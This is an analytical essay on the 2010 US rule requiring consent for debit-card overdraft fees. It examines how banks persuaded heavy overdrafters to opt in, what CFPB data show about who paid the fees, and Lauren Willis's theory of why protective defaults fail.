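Consultants openly advised banks to target heavy overdraft users. The Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Groups’ Comments to the CPFB* (2012), filed jointly with the Center for Responsible Lending and the National Consumer Law Center, quotes consultants who told banks to call any customer "in the top 29% of abusers" and to "entice" these customers with gifts and cash because they were the most profitable. The consultants also presented the new rule as a chance for aggressive marketers to maintain or even increase their overdraft revenue. The groups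 opposed the fees and presumably chose the most damaging quotations, but the consultants were selling their services to banks and had no reason to say such things unless they thought bankers would find them persuasive.

Other consultants described the customers whose consent was valuable to banks. In March 2010, more than 200 banks paid $199 each to attend an online seminar by David Peterson. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, his presentation described a typical overdraft user as someone who lives from paycheck to paycheck, pays no attention to account balances, and will make a transaction despite knowing it will cause a fee. It also included several pages on the "five stages of overdraft grief". American Banker's *Overdraft's demise may be overblown* reports a study by the consultant Acton, which attributed 81 percent of overdrafts to heavy users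 and predicted that they would pay even $45 for each one. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Bankers Mislead, Cajole Customers on Overdraft Fees as Opt-In Deadline Nears* added that the people likely to overdraw most were also likely to be low-income, single and nonwhite.

Willis reports that at least one institution passed the incentive on to its staff, paying employees a bonus for persuading past users of overdraft coverage to opt in. Her evidence is a trade journal's report on an Iowa credit union whose face-to-face pitches had raised its opt-in rate. The campaign made agreeing easiest for customers approached this way, because an employee came to them, explained the choice and took their answer.

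Banks' persuasion may not be the only reason frequent overdrafters opted in more often. They had also used coverage more than anyone else, and some may have valued it. Because banks focused their efforts on these customers, a high opt-in rate among them is not enough on its own to distinguish the effect of persuasion from demand for coverage.

### What customers gave as their reasons

In April 2011, the Center for Responsible Lending published a survey that asked customers why they had opted in. The Center campaigns against overdraft fees, and in the 2012 comments it asked the CFPB to prohibit them on one-time card purchases and cash-machine withdrawals. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Studies say bank customers still confused by debit-card overdraft policies* (2011) described a random sample of about 1,000 checking-account customers. CBS News' *Scared Stupid*, which printed the question in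 full, put the sample at 916 adults who actively used their accounts. Of these, 33 percent said they had opted in, so the findings about their reasons rest on roughly 300 people.

Interviewers asked these people how important each of nine factors had been in their decision, on a scale from "very important" to "not a factor at all". They varied the order of the factors and cautioned that some of the statements might not be true for the person's bank. The Center reported three main results:

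- 64 percent gave avoiding bounced paper checks as an important reason, although the opt-in did not apply to checks.
- 60 percent gave avoiding a fee for a declined debit card as an important reason, although there was no such fee.
- For almost half, stopping the bank's repeated requests was a factor.

Feddis, speaking for the American Bankers Association, objected that the survey offered incorrect answers, which she called "trick answers". Her objection has some force, because the item about declined cards stated that without coverage "you still would be charged a fee" and then asked how much this had mattered. Someone who had never thought about it might have learned of the supposed fee from the interviewer and agreed that it sounded important. An open question would have avoided this but would probably have missed people who remembered a reason only when someone mentioned it. The general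 caution about untrue statements reduced the problem but did not remove it.

The figures are also not fully comparable. For checks and declined cards, the Center for Responsible Lending reported how many people called the reason important, but for the repeated requests it reported how many called them a factor, which could include people who rated them of low importance. The list also contained reasons an informed customer might give, such as not wanting the card declined at the checkout, or considering the fee reasonable for making sure payments went through. Neither the Center's summary nor its press release, *Banks collect overdraft opt-ins through high-pressure tactics*, gives figures for these.

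Because respondents could call several reasons important, the survey cannot show how many would have refused if they had known the facts. The Center's conclusion that a 33 percent opt-in rate exaggerated real interest in coverage is therefore plausible but unproven. The survey is stronger evidence that many people who had opted in misunderstood the coverage. The mistake about checks is especially revealing because covering a card purchase can use up money that would have paid a check, making the check more likely to overdraw the account or bounce.

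### Banks that did not seek consent

Some large banks chose not to charge for overdrafts on card purchases. According to the consumer groups' comments, Citibank had never charged overdraft fees on card purchases or cash withdrawals, and HSBC had stopped charging them. Bank of America, the largest issuer of debit cards, stopped charging for overdrafts on card purchases in 2010. By mid-2012, three of the twelve largest banks did not charge for them.

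A Bank of America executive said customers kept asking the bank not to let them spend money they did not have. The bank found that complaints fell sharply and satisfaction rose after the change. These are the bank's own findings and do not measure how many customers missed the service, but they show that a large bank could give up these fees without driving away large numbers of angry customers. Willis also notes that some banks did not pursue overdraft revenue energetically after the rule. The consumer groups still worried that investors would press the banks that had stopped charging to start again, since most of their competitors collected the fees.

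Some smaller banks may have had no practical way to offer customers the opt-in. Feddis discussed banks whose outside data processor could turn card coverage on for all customers or for none, but not for individuals. She advised that such a bank would probably have to end card coverage. Its customers would have kept the default without being asked, so a count of people who did not opt in could include some who never had the chance.

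Banks could also have asked for consent at each withdrawal. In 2005, federal regulators had recommended that banks warn customers, where feasible, when a withdrawal might trigger an overdraft fee, and let them cancel the withdrawal. Feddis mentioned in February 2010 that some banks allowed overdrafts at cash machines and that customers might see such a warning on the screen, but she did not name the banks or say how common the practice was. Federal regulations did not require these warnings, and the new rule required consent only once.

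A warning at each withdrawal would have countered several of the campaign's tactics. Customers would have learned about the fee just before incurring it, when it was no longer a remote possibility, and agreeing once would not have committed them to paying the next time. Companies already used similar repetition to keep customers on defaults that suited the companies. Willis gives the example of Microsoft's Internet Explorer 8, which let advertisers track users by default and made anyone who objected turn tracking off every time the program started. Requiring consent for each overdraft would have used the same inconvenience to protect customers.

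The consumer groups supported warnings at the time of the transaction but argued in their 2012 comments that even consent given at that moment had never adequately protected customers from an abusive product. A customer who needed cash could read the warning and still accept the same high fee, and the bank would then take repayment from the next deposit before the customer could pay for rent or food.

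## 2010 to 2017: who opted in and what it cost them

The CFPB began collecting overdraft records from banks in 2012, and its researchers published three studies based on those records. All three cover a small group of large banks, each with more than $10 billion in assets, whose names the agency keeps confidential. These banks held a large share of US checking deposits, but they were not a random sample, and the group included no credit unions or small banks.

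The CFPB's first study, published in June 2013, used totals that the banks had calculated themselves for 2010 and 2011. The banks did not all count the same way. For example, some tracked every account open at any time in the year, while others tracked only those still open at its end. The agency then obtained records of individual accounts and transactions, which were used in two papers in its *Data Point* series. Bakker, Kelly and colleagues (2014) analyzed about two million accounts over the 18 months to June 2012, leaving out those that customers hardly used. Low, Nagypál and colleagues (2017) took about 240,000 accounts from the same records, covering July 2011 to June 2012, and added information from the holders' credit files. The three studies therefore cover roughly the first two years under the rule.

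Each study singles out accounts with more than ten overdrafts, but they count different things over different periods:

| Study | Heavy overdrafter | Opt-in rate, all accounts |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB, 2013 | More than 10 overdrafts and returned payments in the first half of 2010 | 15.2% at the end of 2010, 16.1% at the end of 2011 |
| Bakker and colleagues, 2014 | More than 10 overdrafts in 12 months, not counting returned payments | 14.3% |
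| Low and colleagues, 2017 | More than 10 overdrafts and returned payments in 12 months | About 14% (calculated from their figures) |

The 2013 study's cutoff of more than ten in six months is about twice as strict as more than ten in a year, so its heavy overdrafters are a smaller and more extreme group. The study also used a 12-month count for 2011, but not to compare opt-in rates.

### Who opted in

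Roughly five out of six accounts at these banks kept the protective default. The 16.1 percent opt-in rate for the end of 2011 excludes banks that did not offer the opt-in. Bakker and colleagues included those banks and counted all their accounts as not opted in, which lowers their figure. A footnote in the 2013 study gives 21.4 percent for the same date without explaining the difference, but the main text, chart and conclusion all give 16.1 percent.

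Customers who opened an account during 2011 opted in more often, at an average rate of 22.3 percent. The rate for new accounts ranged from under 10 percent at one bank to over 40 percent at another, and it passed 50 percent at some of the banks in 2012. The CFPB thought new customers opted in more because staff could get an answer from them in person when they opened the account, whereas existing customers who ignored the bank's letters kept the default. One would expect this from a forced choice, but new customers may also have been more likely to overdraw. Bakker and colleagues found that 10.7 percent of accounts held by people aged 18 to 25 had more than ten overdrafts a year, compared with 2.8 percent of accounts held by people 62 or over, and young people presumably open a large share of new accounts.

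Bakker and colleagues report that customers in the banks' records very rarely changed their opt-in status once they had made a choice.

The best evidence on who agreed comes from the 2013 study, which grouped accounts by their overdrafts and returned payments between January and June 2010 and then checked which had opted in by December. Nearly all of this past use came before the new default, when banks could charge for card overdrafts without asking. Opting in therefore cannot explain why these accounts overdrew so often, as it might in the two later studies. The opt-in rate rose with each level of past use, from 11.3 percent of accounts with no overdrafts or returned payments to 44.7 percent of those with more than ten. These heavy overdrafters were about three times as likely to opt in as the average account holder (44.7 ÷ 15.2 = 2.9). Still, averaged across the study banks, 55.3 percent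 of them did not opt in.

Opt-in rates varied widely between banks around that average. At the two banks with the highest rates, an average of 65.6 percent of heavy overdrafters opted in, compared with 16.2 percent at the two with the lowest. Most heavy overdrafters kept the default overall, but at some large banks most gave it up. At the bank with the highest rate, heavy overdrafters were more than four times as likely to opt in as other customers.

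Differences in clientele probably explain less of this gap than of the differences in overall opt-in rates, because all these accounts had more than ten overdrafts or returned payments in the same six months. They could still explain part of it, since one bank may have had more customers who overdrew mainly by check and so had little reason to want card coverage. The CFPB thought the variation among heavy overdrafters might reflect "known differences in marketing approaches", but it did not publish which bank used which approach, so nobody outside the agency can check this.

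### How many of those who opted in were heavy overdrafters

A group can be very likely to opt in and still make up a small part of everyone who does. The 2013 study gives the share of accounts in each category of past use, which is enough to work out the proportions. Suppose a bank has 1,000 accounts with the same mix as the study banks:

| Overdrafts and returned payments, January to June 2010 | Accounts | Opt-in rate | Accounts opted in | Share of opted-in accounts |
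|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 810 | 11.3% | 92 | 60% |
| 1 to 3 | 103 | 27.1% | 28 | 18% |
| 4 to 10 | 56 | 34.6% | 19 | 13% |
| More than 10 | 31 | 44.7% | 14 | 9% |
| All | 1,000 | 15.3% | 153 | 100% |

(The total differs slightly from the published 15.2 percent because of rounding.)

Only 14 of the 153 accounts that opted in, or 9 percent, belonged to heavy overdrafters, and 17 heavy overdrafters did not opt in. Most of the accounts that opted in had not been overdrawn in the previous six months.

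The later studies put the share of heavy overdrafters among opted-in accounts about twice as high. Bakker and colleagues found that 17.8 percent of opted-in accounts had more than ten overdrafts in a year, and figures from Low and colleagues imply about 20 percent. These results are compatible with the 9 percent, because passing ten overdrafts in a year takes fewer per month than passing ten in six months, and both later studies left out barely used accounts, which seldom overdraw. They also measured overdrafts after customers had made their choice, so some accounts may have passed ten only because the bank had begun to approve purchases it would otherwise have declined.

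Low and colleagues found that 30.5 percent of heavy overdrafters had opted in, compared with 12.2 percent of other accounts. The first figure is well below 44.7 percent, but the difference does not show that opt-in rates fell among heavy overdrafters, because Low and colleagues studied a broader group of them and a different selection of banks.

Nonetheless, according to Bakker and colleagues, 84.3 percent of the overdraft fees on opted-in accounts came from the 17.8 percent of those accounts with more than ten overdrafts. Another 54.4 percent had no overdrafts all year, so opting in cost their holders nothing in that period.

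### Why other sources give different rates

Published opt-in rates range from 16 to about 60 percent. The 16 percent figure comes from 18 large banks in the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, and agrees with the CFPB's figure. The 60 percent figure comes from a 2012 survey by the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), which represents small banks.

The 60 percent is an average for the association's members that let customers opt in. In the same survey, 41 percent of community banks said they approved card transactions only when the account held enough money, so their customers had nothing to opt in to. If these banks counted as having a rate of zero, and all banks were the same size, the average would fall to about 35 percent. The CFPB weighted each bank by its number of accounts, but it quotes the 60 percent without saying how the association calculated it. An average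 that gave a bank with one branch as much weight as a bank with fifty could be quite different.

Even so, small banks may have had much higher opt-in rates, though their customers did not overdraw more. CU Times (2012), reporting on the same ICBA research, found that just under 15 percent of community bank customers had paid an overdraft fee in the past year, compared with 24 percent of customers of the largest banks. Opt-in rates may have been higher at small banks because staff talked to more of their customers face to face. That would fit the CFPB's explanation for new accounts, but none of these sources tested it.

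Trade association surveys also tend to cover different banks from those the CFPB examined. In its response to the CFPB's first study, the American Bankers Association (2013) drew on a survey of 123 members, 93 percent of which had less than $10 billion in assets. Banks that small could not have been in the CFPB's sample. The association acknowledged that its survey underrepresented customers of the 100 largest banks.

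In the Center for Responsible Lending's survey, 33 percent of account holders said they had opted in, about twice the share in large banks' records. The survey counted people and the banks counted accounts, so someone who had opted in on one of three accounts would count as a yes in the survey, while the records would show one account opted in and two not. Some people may also have confused card coverage with other services. At the CFPB's study banks, 28 percent of accounts were linked to a savings or other deposit account to cover shortfalls, and customers could easily remember signing up for this kind of "overdraft protection." Some customers made the opposite mistake, like the fee-payers in Pew's surveys who did not believe that they had opted in.

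For the large banks, the records are much better evidence than any survey, but the 16 percent figure does not establish a national rate.

### What heavy overdrafters saved by declining

The CFPB's 2013 study compared the fees on each account in the first half of 2010 with those in the second half, when the new default came into force. It used only accounts that were open all year. The changes in average overdraft and NSF fees were as follows:

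| Overdrafts and returned payments, January to June 2010 | Change in fees, opted in | Change in fees, not opted in | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | +$28 | −$20 | −$47 |
| 4 to 10 | +$6 | −$114 | −$120 |
| More than 10 | −$107 | −$453 | −$347 |

(The CFPB rounded the differences separately.)

Heavy overdrafters who declined coverage paid $453, or 63 percent, less in fees in the second half of the year than in the first. That works out to a drop from about $720 to about $270. The remaining fees were presumably mostly for checks and scheduled payments, which the rule did not cover. Their overdrafts and returned payments fell from an average of 21.5 to 8.4.

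In its press release, the CFPB (2013) said that these customers had reduced their fees by more than $450 "by opting out". This credits too much to their decision by attributing the whole fall to it. The study picked out heavy overdrafters by their record in one half year. Some of them overdrew regularly, but others had just been through a bad few months, perhaps after losing a job or paying for a car repair, and would have overdrawn less in the next half year whatever they decided. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects any group chosen for an extreme result.

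Heavy overdrafters who opted in give a rough idea of how large this effect was. They kept the coverage they already had, and their fees still fell by $107. Subtracting this from the $453 drop among those who did not opt in gives what the CFPB calls the "net reduction" of $347, or 49 percent of fees. The Center for Responsible Lending used this better figure in its statement on the study, saying that not opting in had saved frequent overdrafters $347 in six months.

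Calling even this $347 a saving assumes that the two groups would have changed alike if they had made the same choice. The CFPB noted that people who expected to overdraw again may have been more likely to opt in. If so, part of the $347 reflects a difference in who joined each group. The figures for light overdrafters suggest that this happened. Among accounts with one to three overdrafts or returned payments, those that opted in had 0.9 more in the second half of the year, while those that did not had 0.6 fewer. Opting in only preserved the coverage the first group already had, so it cannot easily explain their increase. These customers were probably going to overdraw more anyway, and may have expected to.

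Other features of the comparison make the estimate too low. The old default still applied to existing customers for about six weeks of the second half of 2010. Some customers also opted in late in the year and paid no card overdraft fees in the meantime. New disclosure rules and changes in some banks' fee policies affected both groups in 2010, and the comparison removes their influence only if the effects were equal.

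The $347 figure is a reasonable estimate for a typical heavy overdrafter who declined, though the CFPB could not measure its margin of error. It is better evidence than the comparisons in the two later studies because it comes from following the same accounts before and after the change. However, it covers only overdraft and NSF fees. Customers whose cards no longer worked on an empty account may have borrowed elsewhere or gone without, and the study did not track either. The figure also doesn't show whether customers wanted the coverage enough to pay for it, which is disputed.

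### Seven times the fees

The CFPB looked at all accounts, including inactive ones, and found that those that had opted in paid an average of $196 in overdraft and NSF fees in 2011, compared with $28 for those that had not. Bakker and colleagues excluded inactive accounts and found that opted-in accounts paid an average of $21.61 a month, compared with $2.98 for the others. That is about $259 a year compared with $36, or seven times as much. Based on these averages, opted-in accounts, about one in seven, paid roughly half of all overdraft and NSF fees.

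The sevenfold gap combines two differences. Opted-in accounts averaged 0.6 overdrafts a month and other accounts 0.22, a ratio of 2.7. Banks also charged a fee for 86 percent of the overdrafts on opted-in accounts and 33 percent of those on other accounts, a ratio of 2.6. Multiplying the two ratios gives about seven.

The second difference largely follows from the rule. The first could be a selection effect, since the 2013 study had shown that people who overdrew a lot were more likely to opt in. Coverage could also cause the difference, since a bank that approves purchases on an empty account allows overdrafts it would otherwise have prevented.

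Payments that the opt-in does not cover help separate these explanations. Bakker and colleagues found that the share of card payments that overdrew the account was 1.9 times as high on opted-in accounts (1.65 against 0.85 percent), but for scheduled electronic payments it was 2.4 times as high, and for checks 3.1 times (2.56 against 0.82 percent). If coverage were the main cause of the extra overdrafts, they should appear mostly on cards. Holders of opted-in accounts also paid three times as much in miscellaneous fees, such as those for stopped payments and returned deposits, which have no obvious connection with card coverage.

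These are strong signs of a selection effect. Coverage may also contribute to the extra check overdrafts, since a covered card purchase leaves less money for the next check. Bakker and colleagues did not try to separate the two explanations and said that would require further study. The fee comparison accurately shows who paid, but it greatly overstates the effect of opting in on an average customer.

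### Thirteen more fees on four more overdrafts

Low and colleagues narrowed the comparison to frequent overdrafters and found that those who had opted in closely resembled those who had not. The two groups' median credit scores were 571 and 573, and their median end-of-day balances were $312 and $304. The opted-in group used their debit cards slightly less and had somewhat larger monthly deposits ($2,643 against $2,211).

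The median opted-in account had 22 overdrafts in the year, paid 19 overdraft fees and got one refunded. The median account without coverage had 18 overdrafts and paid five fees. After the refund, the opted-in account paid 13 more fees, which cost $442 a year at the usual $34 each, although it had only four more overdrafts. The averages, which very heavy users pull up, differ more, by about 20 fees and about eight overdrafts.

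Low and colleagues attribute this to card purchases. The median heavy overdrafter who had opted in had 12 card overdrafts with a fee and one without. The median for those who had not opted in was none with a fee and 12 without. The two groups had about the same number of card overdrafts, but banks could charge fees for them only to customers who had opted in.

Most of these overdrafts probably began as purchases the account could cover when the bank approved them. The Federal Reserve had refused to let banks charge for such overdrafts without consent. Suppose a customer with $100 buys something for $45 by card, and the bank approves it. Before the purchase settles, an $80 check arrives and leaves the account $25 short. The bank will probably charge a fee for the check whether or not the customer has opted in. When the card purchase settles the next day, the account is already overdrawn, so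 a customer who has opted in will probably pay a second fee, while one who hasn't will pay nothing more.

If this explanation is right, opted-in customers paid many of their fees on purchases that the bank had approved when the balance was sufficient and would have approved without their consent. The advertisements that had persuaded people to opt in described emergencies in which the card would otherwise fail. Low and colleagues call their explanation only the most likely one. The records do not allow a direct test because they omit declined purchases and the balance at the moment of approval. If coverage had allowed many purchases that would otherwise have been declined, opted-in customers should have completed more purchases, but they made 26.2 card purchases a month, against 28.0 for customers who had not opted in. That is suggestive at best, since people who opted in may have used their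 cards less for other reasons.

Regression to the mean cannot explain the gap, because Low and colleagues counted overdrafts and fees over the same twelve months rather than comparing one period with a later one. Selection is harder to rule out. They used a statistical procedure to group heavy overdrafters whose accounts were similar in credit score, deposits, variation in the ratio of spending to deposits, and number of months with an overdraft. People without a credit score formed a separate group. In the table, the number before each slash is the median for accounts that had not opted in, and the number after it is the median for those that had. Fees are before refunds.

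| Group of heavy overdrafters | Opt-in rate | Overdrafts a year | Overdraft fees a year | Accounts closed owing money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular deposits | 28.5% | 16 / 18 | 4.4 / 15.6 | 12.9% |
| Lowest credit scores | 24.5% | 15 / 15 | 4 / 13.5 | 11.4% |
| Most overdrafts | 37.9% | 37 / 40 | 11 / 37 | 3.8% |
| Highest credit scores | 25.2% | 15 / 16 | 5 / 14 | 3.7% |
| Largest deposits | 32.8% | 19 / 22 | 7 / 20 | 0.7% |
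| No credit score | 24.5% | 17.3 / 20.6 | 3.4 / 18 | 8.8% |

The fee gap appears in every group. Among people with the lowest credit scores, those who had opted in had the same median number of overdrafts as those who had not, but paid more than three times as many fees. A selection effect could explain this only if the two sets of people differed in some hidden way unrelated to credit, deposits or the number of overdrafts. The simpler explanation is that the rule made card overdrafts free only for those who had not opted in.

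The small difference in the number of overdrafts is less reliable. Low and colleagues compared only people with more than ten overdrafts or returned payments, which in itself makes the two groups look similar. If opting in turned some occasional overdrafters into frequent ones, they would join the opted-in group near its lower limit and reduce its median. Among all accounts, Bakker and colleagues found 2.7 times as many overdrafts on those that had opted in. The 2017 study is therefore good evidence that heavy overdrafters who opted in paid far more for a similar number of overdrafts, but it cannot show how many overdrafts opting in caused.

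### Closed accounts

The banks in the study closed 6.0 percent of accounts against the holder's wishes in 2011, mostly for unpaid negative balances. Banks often report such closures to agencies that other banks check, so the customer may have trouble opening an account elsewhere.

According to the CFPB's 2013 study, banks closed 8.5 percent of opted-in accounts and 5.5 percent of the others, and opted-in accounts had the higher rate at every bank. The agency's press release mentioned only that the rate was more than 2.5 times as high at some banks, although the average was about 1.5 times as high. Among opted-in accounts, the closure rate was 16.6 percent at the two banks where it was highest and 5.4 percent at the two where it was lowest, so the rate differed more between these banks than between opted-in and other accounts overall.

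Coverage could plausibly lead to closures, since each purchase the bank pays on an empty account, and each fee, adds to the debt. But the CFPB compared only fees, not closure rates, before and after the rule, and figures from Low and colleagues are a reason for caution. Their group with the most overdrafts also had the highest opt-in rate, yet banks closed only 3.8 percent of its accounts while money was still owed. These customers overdrew in ten months out of twelve and kept paying the bank back. Such closures were about three times as common in the groups with irregular deposits or the lowest credit scores, although these people overdrew less than half as often.

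Those two groups, and the people without a credit score, had also held their accounts for the shortest time. New customers opted in more often than existing ones, so opted-in accounts may have closed at a higher rate partly because they were newer. None of the three studies checked how much of the difference remained among accounts of the same age and with the same overdraft history.

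## Why customers left the default: Willis's four conditions and later theory

At the large banks the CFPB studied, about five in six accounts kept the protective default, but the customers who paid the most in fees were the likeliest to leave it. Automatic enrollment in retirement plans, on which the Federal Reserve had modeled its rule, had the opposite pattern. It helped most the workers who had been least likely to save. Willis compared the two defaults to explain the difference. She concluded that a default meant to protect people is likely to fail under four conditions:

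- A firm opposes the default strongly enough to spend money on moving people out of it.
- The firm can reach people when they are in a position to leave.
- People find the choice confusing.
- People's own preferences are uncertain or in conflict.

In her abstract, Willis joins the four conditions with "and", but in the article she says that a firm with the motive and the means can defeat a default if people are either confused or unsure what they want. She also says that the list is not complete. For example, people may leave a default because they distrust whoever set it.

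### Motive and access

In the retirement case, nobody who could talk to the employees wanted them to leave the plan. The companies that run these plans often earn more when more workers join, and research Willis cites found that participation makes workers more productive and less likely to quit. Banks, by contrast, lost revenue when customers who overdrew kept the new default.

A firm's motive can also change over time. Mortgage lenders used to leave property taxes and insurance out of the monthly payment because this made a loan look cheaper. US rules then required lenders to collect these costs with the payment on certain high-cost mortgages for at least a year, after which the borrower could opt out. Willis expected most borrowers not to opt out, since a lender gains nothing by making a loan look cheap a year after the borrower takes it out. She gives no figures to test this prediction.

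A firm will spend money on persuading a customer to leave the default only if it expects to earn that money back. Where the firm's gain is the customer's loss, it will therefore try hardest to persuade the people the default would have helped most. This is the most distinctive part of Willis's argument, and it explains the pattern in the bank records better than a general weakness of defaults would. The firm must also be able to identify these people, which banks could do because they had every customer's overdraft history.

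Access includes getting people's attention and making it easy for them to respond, as well as having their address. Customers tend to open a letter from their own bank, and in 2010 they could accept its offer on the spot. Willis contrasts this with a religious group that opposes sex education in schools, which can reach its own members but few other parents. Her most extreme example of access is a police interview. Silence is the default, yet almost all suspects talk even after the police have told them of their right not to. Willis mentions this in a footnote without giving data, and suspects may have reasons to talk that are unrelated to pressure.

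### Why confusion can strengthen or weaken a default

Confusion and uncertain preferences also help strengthen a default that nobody opposes. When people cannot tell their options apart and have no one advising them, they go with the default, as when employees treated a 3 percent savings rate as their company's recommendation. If a bank advises them by phone, they may follow that advice instead.

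Employees understood their retirement plans no better than bank customers understood overdrafts. In 2004, nearly 40 percent of employees could not say correctly whether their plan promised a set pension or built up savings in an account. Overdraft customers often had at least four arrangements to compare, each with its own fees: the default, paid card coverage, a line of credit, and a link to a savings account or credit card. Banks sold card coverage under names such as "Courtesy Pay", "Bounce Protection" and "Overdraft Privilege". According to Willis, even the Federal Reserve's model form was unclear. It used "standard overdraft practices" both for the treatment that came with every account and in connection with the fees for card overdraft coverage, which customers had to request.

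Internet tracking shows how confusion can either keep people in a default or lead them out of it. Willis cites a study in which researchers watched well-educated people who cared about their privacy try to stop companies from tracking them online. None blocked as much tracking as they wanted, and most wrongly believed they had succeeded. Tracking was the default, which suited the companies doing it, so the confusion kept people there. If a law made "do not track" the default, the subject would be just as hard to understand, but websites would have a reason to explain it in a way that led people to agree to tracking.

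Defaults are also stronger when people are unsure what they want, a claim supported by an experiment with low-income taxpayers. Putting part of their refund into savings by default did not make them more likely to save than asking them whether they wanted to. No firm opposed this default, and it probably failed because most of them had already planned how to spend the money.

Willis also claims that settled preferences and a good understanding protect people from a firm's persuasion, but the evidence for this is thinner. She expects bank employees to have overdraft coverage on their own accounts only if they really want it, regardless of the default or the marketing. This is plausible, but she has no data on their accounts.

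Willis infers, partly from a 2012 Pew survey, that overdraft customers' preferences were weak or conflicted. More than three quarters of those who had overdrawn in the past year said they would rather have a card purchase declined than pay a $35 fee, and 90 percent said they had overdrawn by mistake. People who do not expect to overdraw have little reason to think hard about coverage. But the survey does not show that those who opted in were acting against their preferences. Just over half of people with more than ten overdrafts preferred to have purchases declined, and a similar share of heavy overdrafters at the CFPB's study banks had not opted in. These are different groups, but the figures would look much like this if most people had got what they wanted.

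### Credit card fees: removing the motive

The Credit CARD Act of 2009 required card issuers to get a cardholder's consent before charging a fee for spending over the credit limit, much as the Federal Reserve's rule did for card overdrafts. But the credit card rules also limited the fee itself. It had to reflect the issuer's costs or stay within a fixed amount, $25 or in some cases $35. It could not be larger than the amount the cardholder had spent over the limit, and the issuer could charge it only once per billing cycle.

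Similar limits would have made overdrafts far less profitable. A customer who overdrew by $20 would have paid at most $20, instead of the median fee of $27. The customer who paid $238 for a day of small purchases would have paid one fee. One $35 fee a month would come to $420 a year, while the accounts in the FDIC's data with 20 or more overdrafts and returned payments paid an average of $1,610 a year.

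According to Willis, most issuers decided that the restricted over-limit fee was not worth a campaign for customers' consent. Her source is an August 2009 trade press report that issuers were dropping over-limit fees because the expected returns no longer justified the costs. Issuers had the same access to their customers as banks did, and over-limit fees were hardly easier to understand than overdraft fees, but issuers could earn less from the fee.

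This supports the idea that a default lasts longer when firms have less reason to fight it. It is weak evidence about whether cardholders would have kept the default if issuers had campaigned against it, because most issuers did not try. The consent requirement and the limits also arrived together, so we cannot tell what either would have done alone. Card issuers and banks had different incentives to begin with, because a card issuer earns interest on the balance and may willingly approve a purchase over the limit without a fee, whereas a bank that covers an overdraft usually earns only the fee.

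### Swedish pensions: advertising without control of the form

Sweden required citizens to put part of their earnings into a retirement account and invested the money in a low-cost default fund unless they chose another. The government ran the process, so fund companies could not design the form, require an answer or approach savers at a branch. They advertised heavily instead. Willis cites research by the economist Henrik Cronqvist showing that the companies selling the highest-priced funds, which had the most to gain, were very successful at drawing savers out of the default.

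In the Swedish pension case, the government had already taken away most of the tools that banks used in 2010. If access required control of the form, the default should have held, but it did not. Advertising was apparently enough when everyone had to decide about their pension at a known time.

However, the government had also advised citizens to choose for themselves rather than rely on the default. This removed the implicit recommendation that a default usually carries, and Willis thinks it made savers more receptive to the advertisements. Some people may therefore have left on the government's advice, and the advertisements then influenced where they went. The Swedish case is good evidence that firms can steer people into expensive products without controlling the process, but weaker evidence that advertising can draw people away from a default the government recommends.

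### Tracking: who controls the question

Control of the form could still matter, since most of the banks' tactics depended on it. But when Microsoft announced that its next browser would by default ask websites not to track users, tracking companies promptly said they would ignore the request, and the browser could not enforce it. Willis added that even if a browser could block tracking, websites might offer perks to people who agreed to it or refuse entry to those who did not.

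Apple's tracking prompt, introduced on iPhones in 2021, gave the opposed firms less control. An app that wants to track a user across other companies' apps and websites must ask through a box that Apple's software displays. The app can add a line of explanation but cannot reword the choices. If the user refuses, the phone withholds the identifier that advertisers use to recognize it. Many app makers had a strong motive to win consent and constant access to their users, but they could not design the question.

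By Willis's reasoning, Apple's prompt should produce far fewer agreements than one designed by the app makers. But the consent rate for Apple's prompt could not confirm this alone. Apple changed the default when it introduced the prompt, so a fall in tracking could come from either change. A better test would compare users who saw Apple's prompt with similar users who saw one written by the app. Apps could also show their own message first, so firms opposed to the default kept some influence.

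### How well the cases fit

Willis adds an example from company law. Almost all US states let shareholders collect damages from directors who fail to take proper care, unless the company's articles say otherwise. Directors draft changes to the articles and decide when shareholders vote on them. Ninety-nine of the 100 largest companies on the Fortune list had adopted such a waiver.

| Case | Who opposed the default | How they could reach people | What happened |
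|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement plans with automatic enrollment | Nobody with access to employees | Not applicable | 86% of new employees in the plan at one company |
| Card overdrafts | Banks | Their own customers, through forms and staff | 15.2% of accounts opted in, and 44.7% of those of heavy overdrafters |
| Over-limit fees | Card issuers, but weakly once the fee was limited | Their own customers, through forms and staff | Most issuers gave up the fee |
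| Swedish pensions | Fund companies | Advertising only | Sellers of high-priced funds drew many savers out |
| Directors' liability | Directors | Drafted the waiver and timed the vote | 99 of 100 large companies adopted it |

Of Willis's four conditions, the cases best support the one about motive. People left the default where a well-placed party opposed it and stayed where nobody did. With over-limit fees, firms lost most of their motive to seek opt-ins and stopped trying. Opt-in rates among heavy overdrafters also varied widely between banks, which may be further evidence, but there is no public record of how hard each bank campaigned.

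The access condition is harder to judge because every opposed party in the table had some access. Testing it would require a firm with a strong motive and no way to reach people, and Willis gives only hypothetical examples of this. The cases are even less informative about confusion and uncertain preferences. Overdraft customers, savers and cardholders all faced confusing choices, so confusion cannot explain why their defaults had different outcomes. Large shareholders presumably had expert advice, which suggests that a party with enough control can sometimes change a default without confusing anyone. The waivers may also have suited shareholders, for instance by making it easier to recruit directors.

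Early readers drew stronger conclusions than the later data support. In a May 2013 review of Willis's article for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, Paul Ohm repeated figures from a study in which banks had persuaded 75 percent of all customers and 98 percent of the most frequent overdrafters to switch. CFPB records published a month later showed rates of roughly 15 and 45 percent at the banks the agency studied. Ohm took the overdraft case as a warning about online privacy, where he thought companies were much better than banks at managing what people notice. The lower figures are consistent with his warning about firms' influence, but not with the idea that defaults hardly matter when a firm opposes them. The overdraft default was slippery mainly in Willis's weaker sense, in that it held fewer people than its designers intended.

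### Leaving a default without understanding it

Willis describes how firms use confusion but does not work out when confused people will stay in a default and when they will leave. *Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2020) offers a theory that separates the effort of switching, called mechanical cost, from the effort of learning enough to choose well. Ticking a box for overdraft coverage takes seconds, but working out whether it is worth having means predicting your balance, the fees and the alternatives. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that only the effort of switching reliably keeps people in a default, whereas economists had usually assumed that both do. When learning takes a lot of effort, people may leave the default without learning anything, which they call uninformed opt-out.

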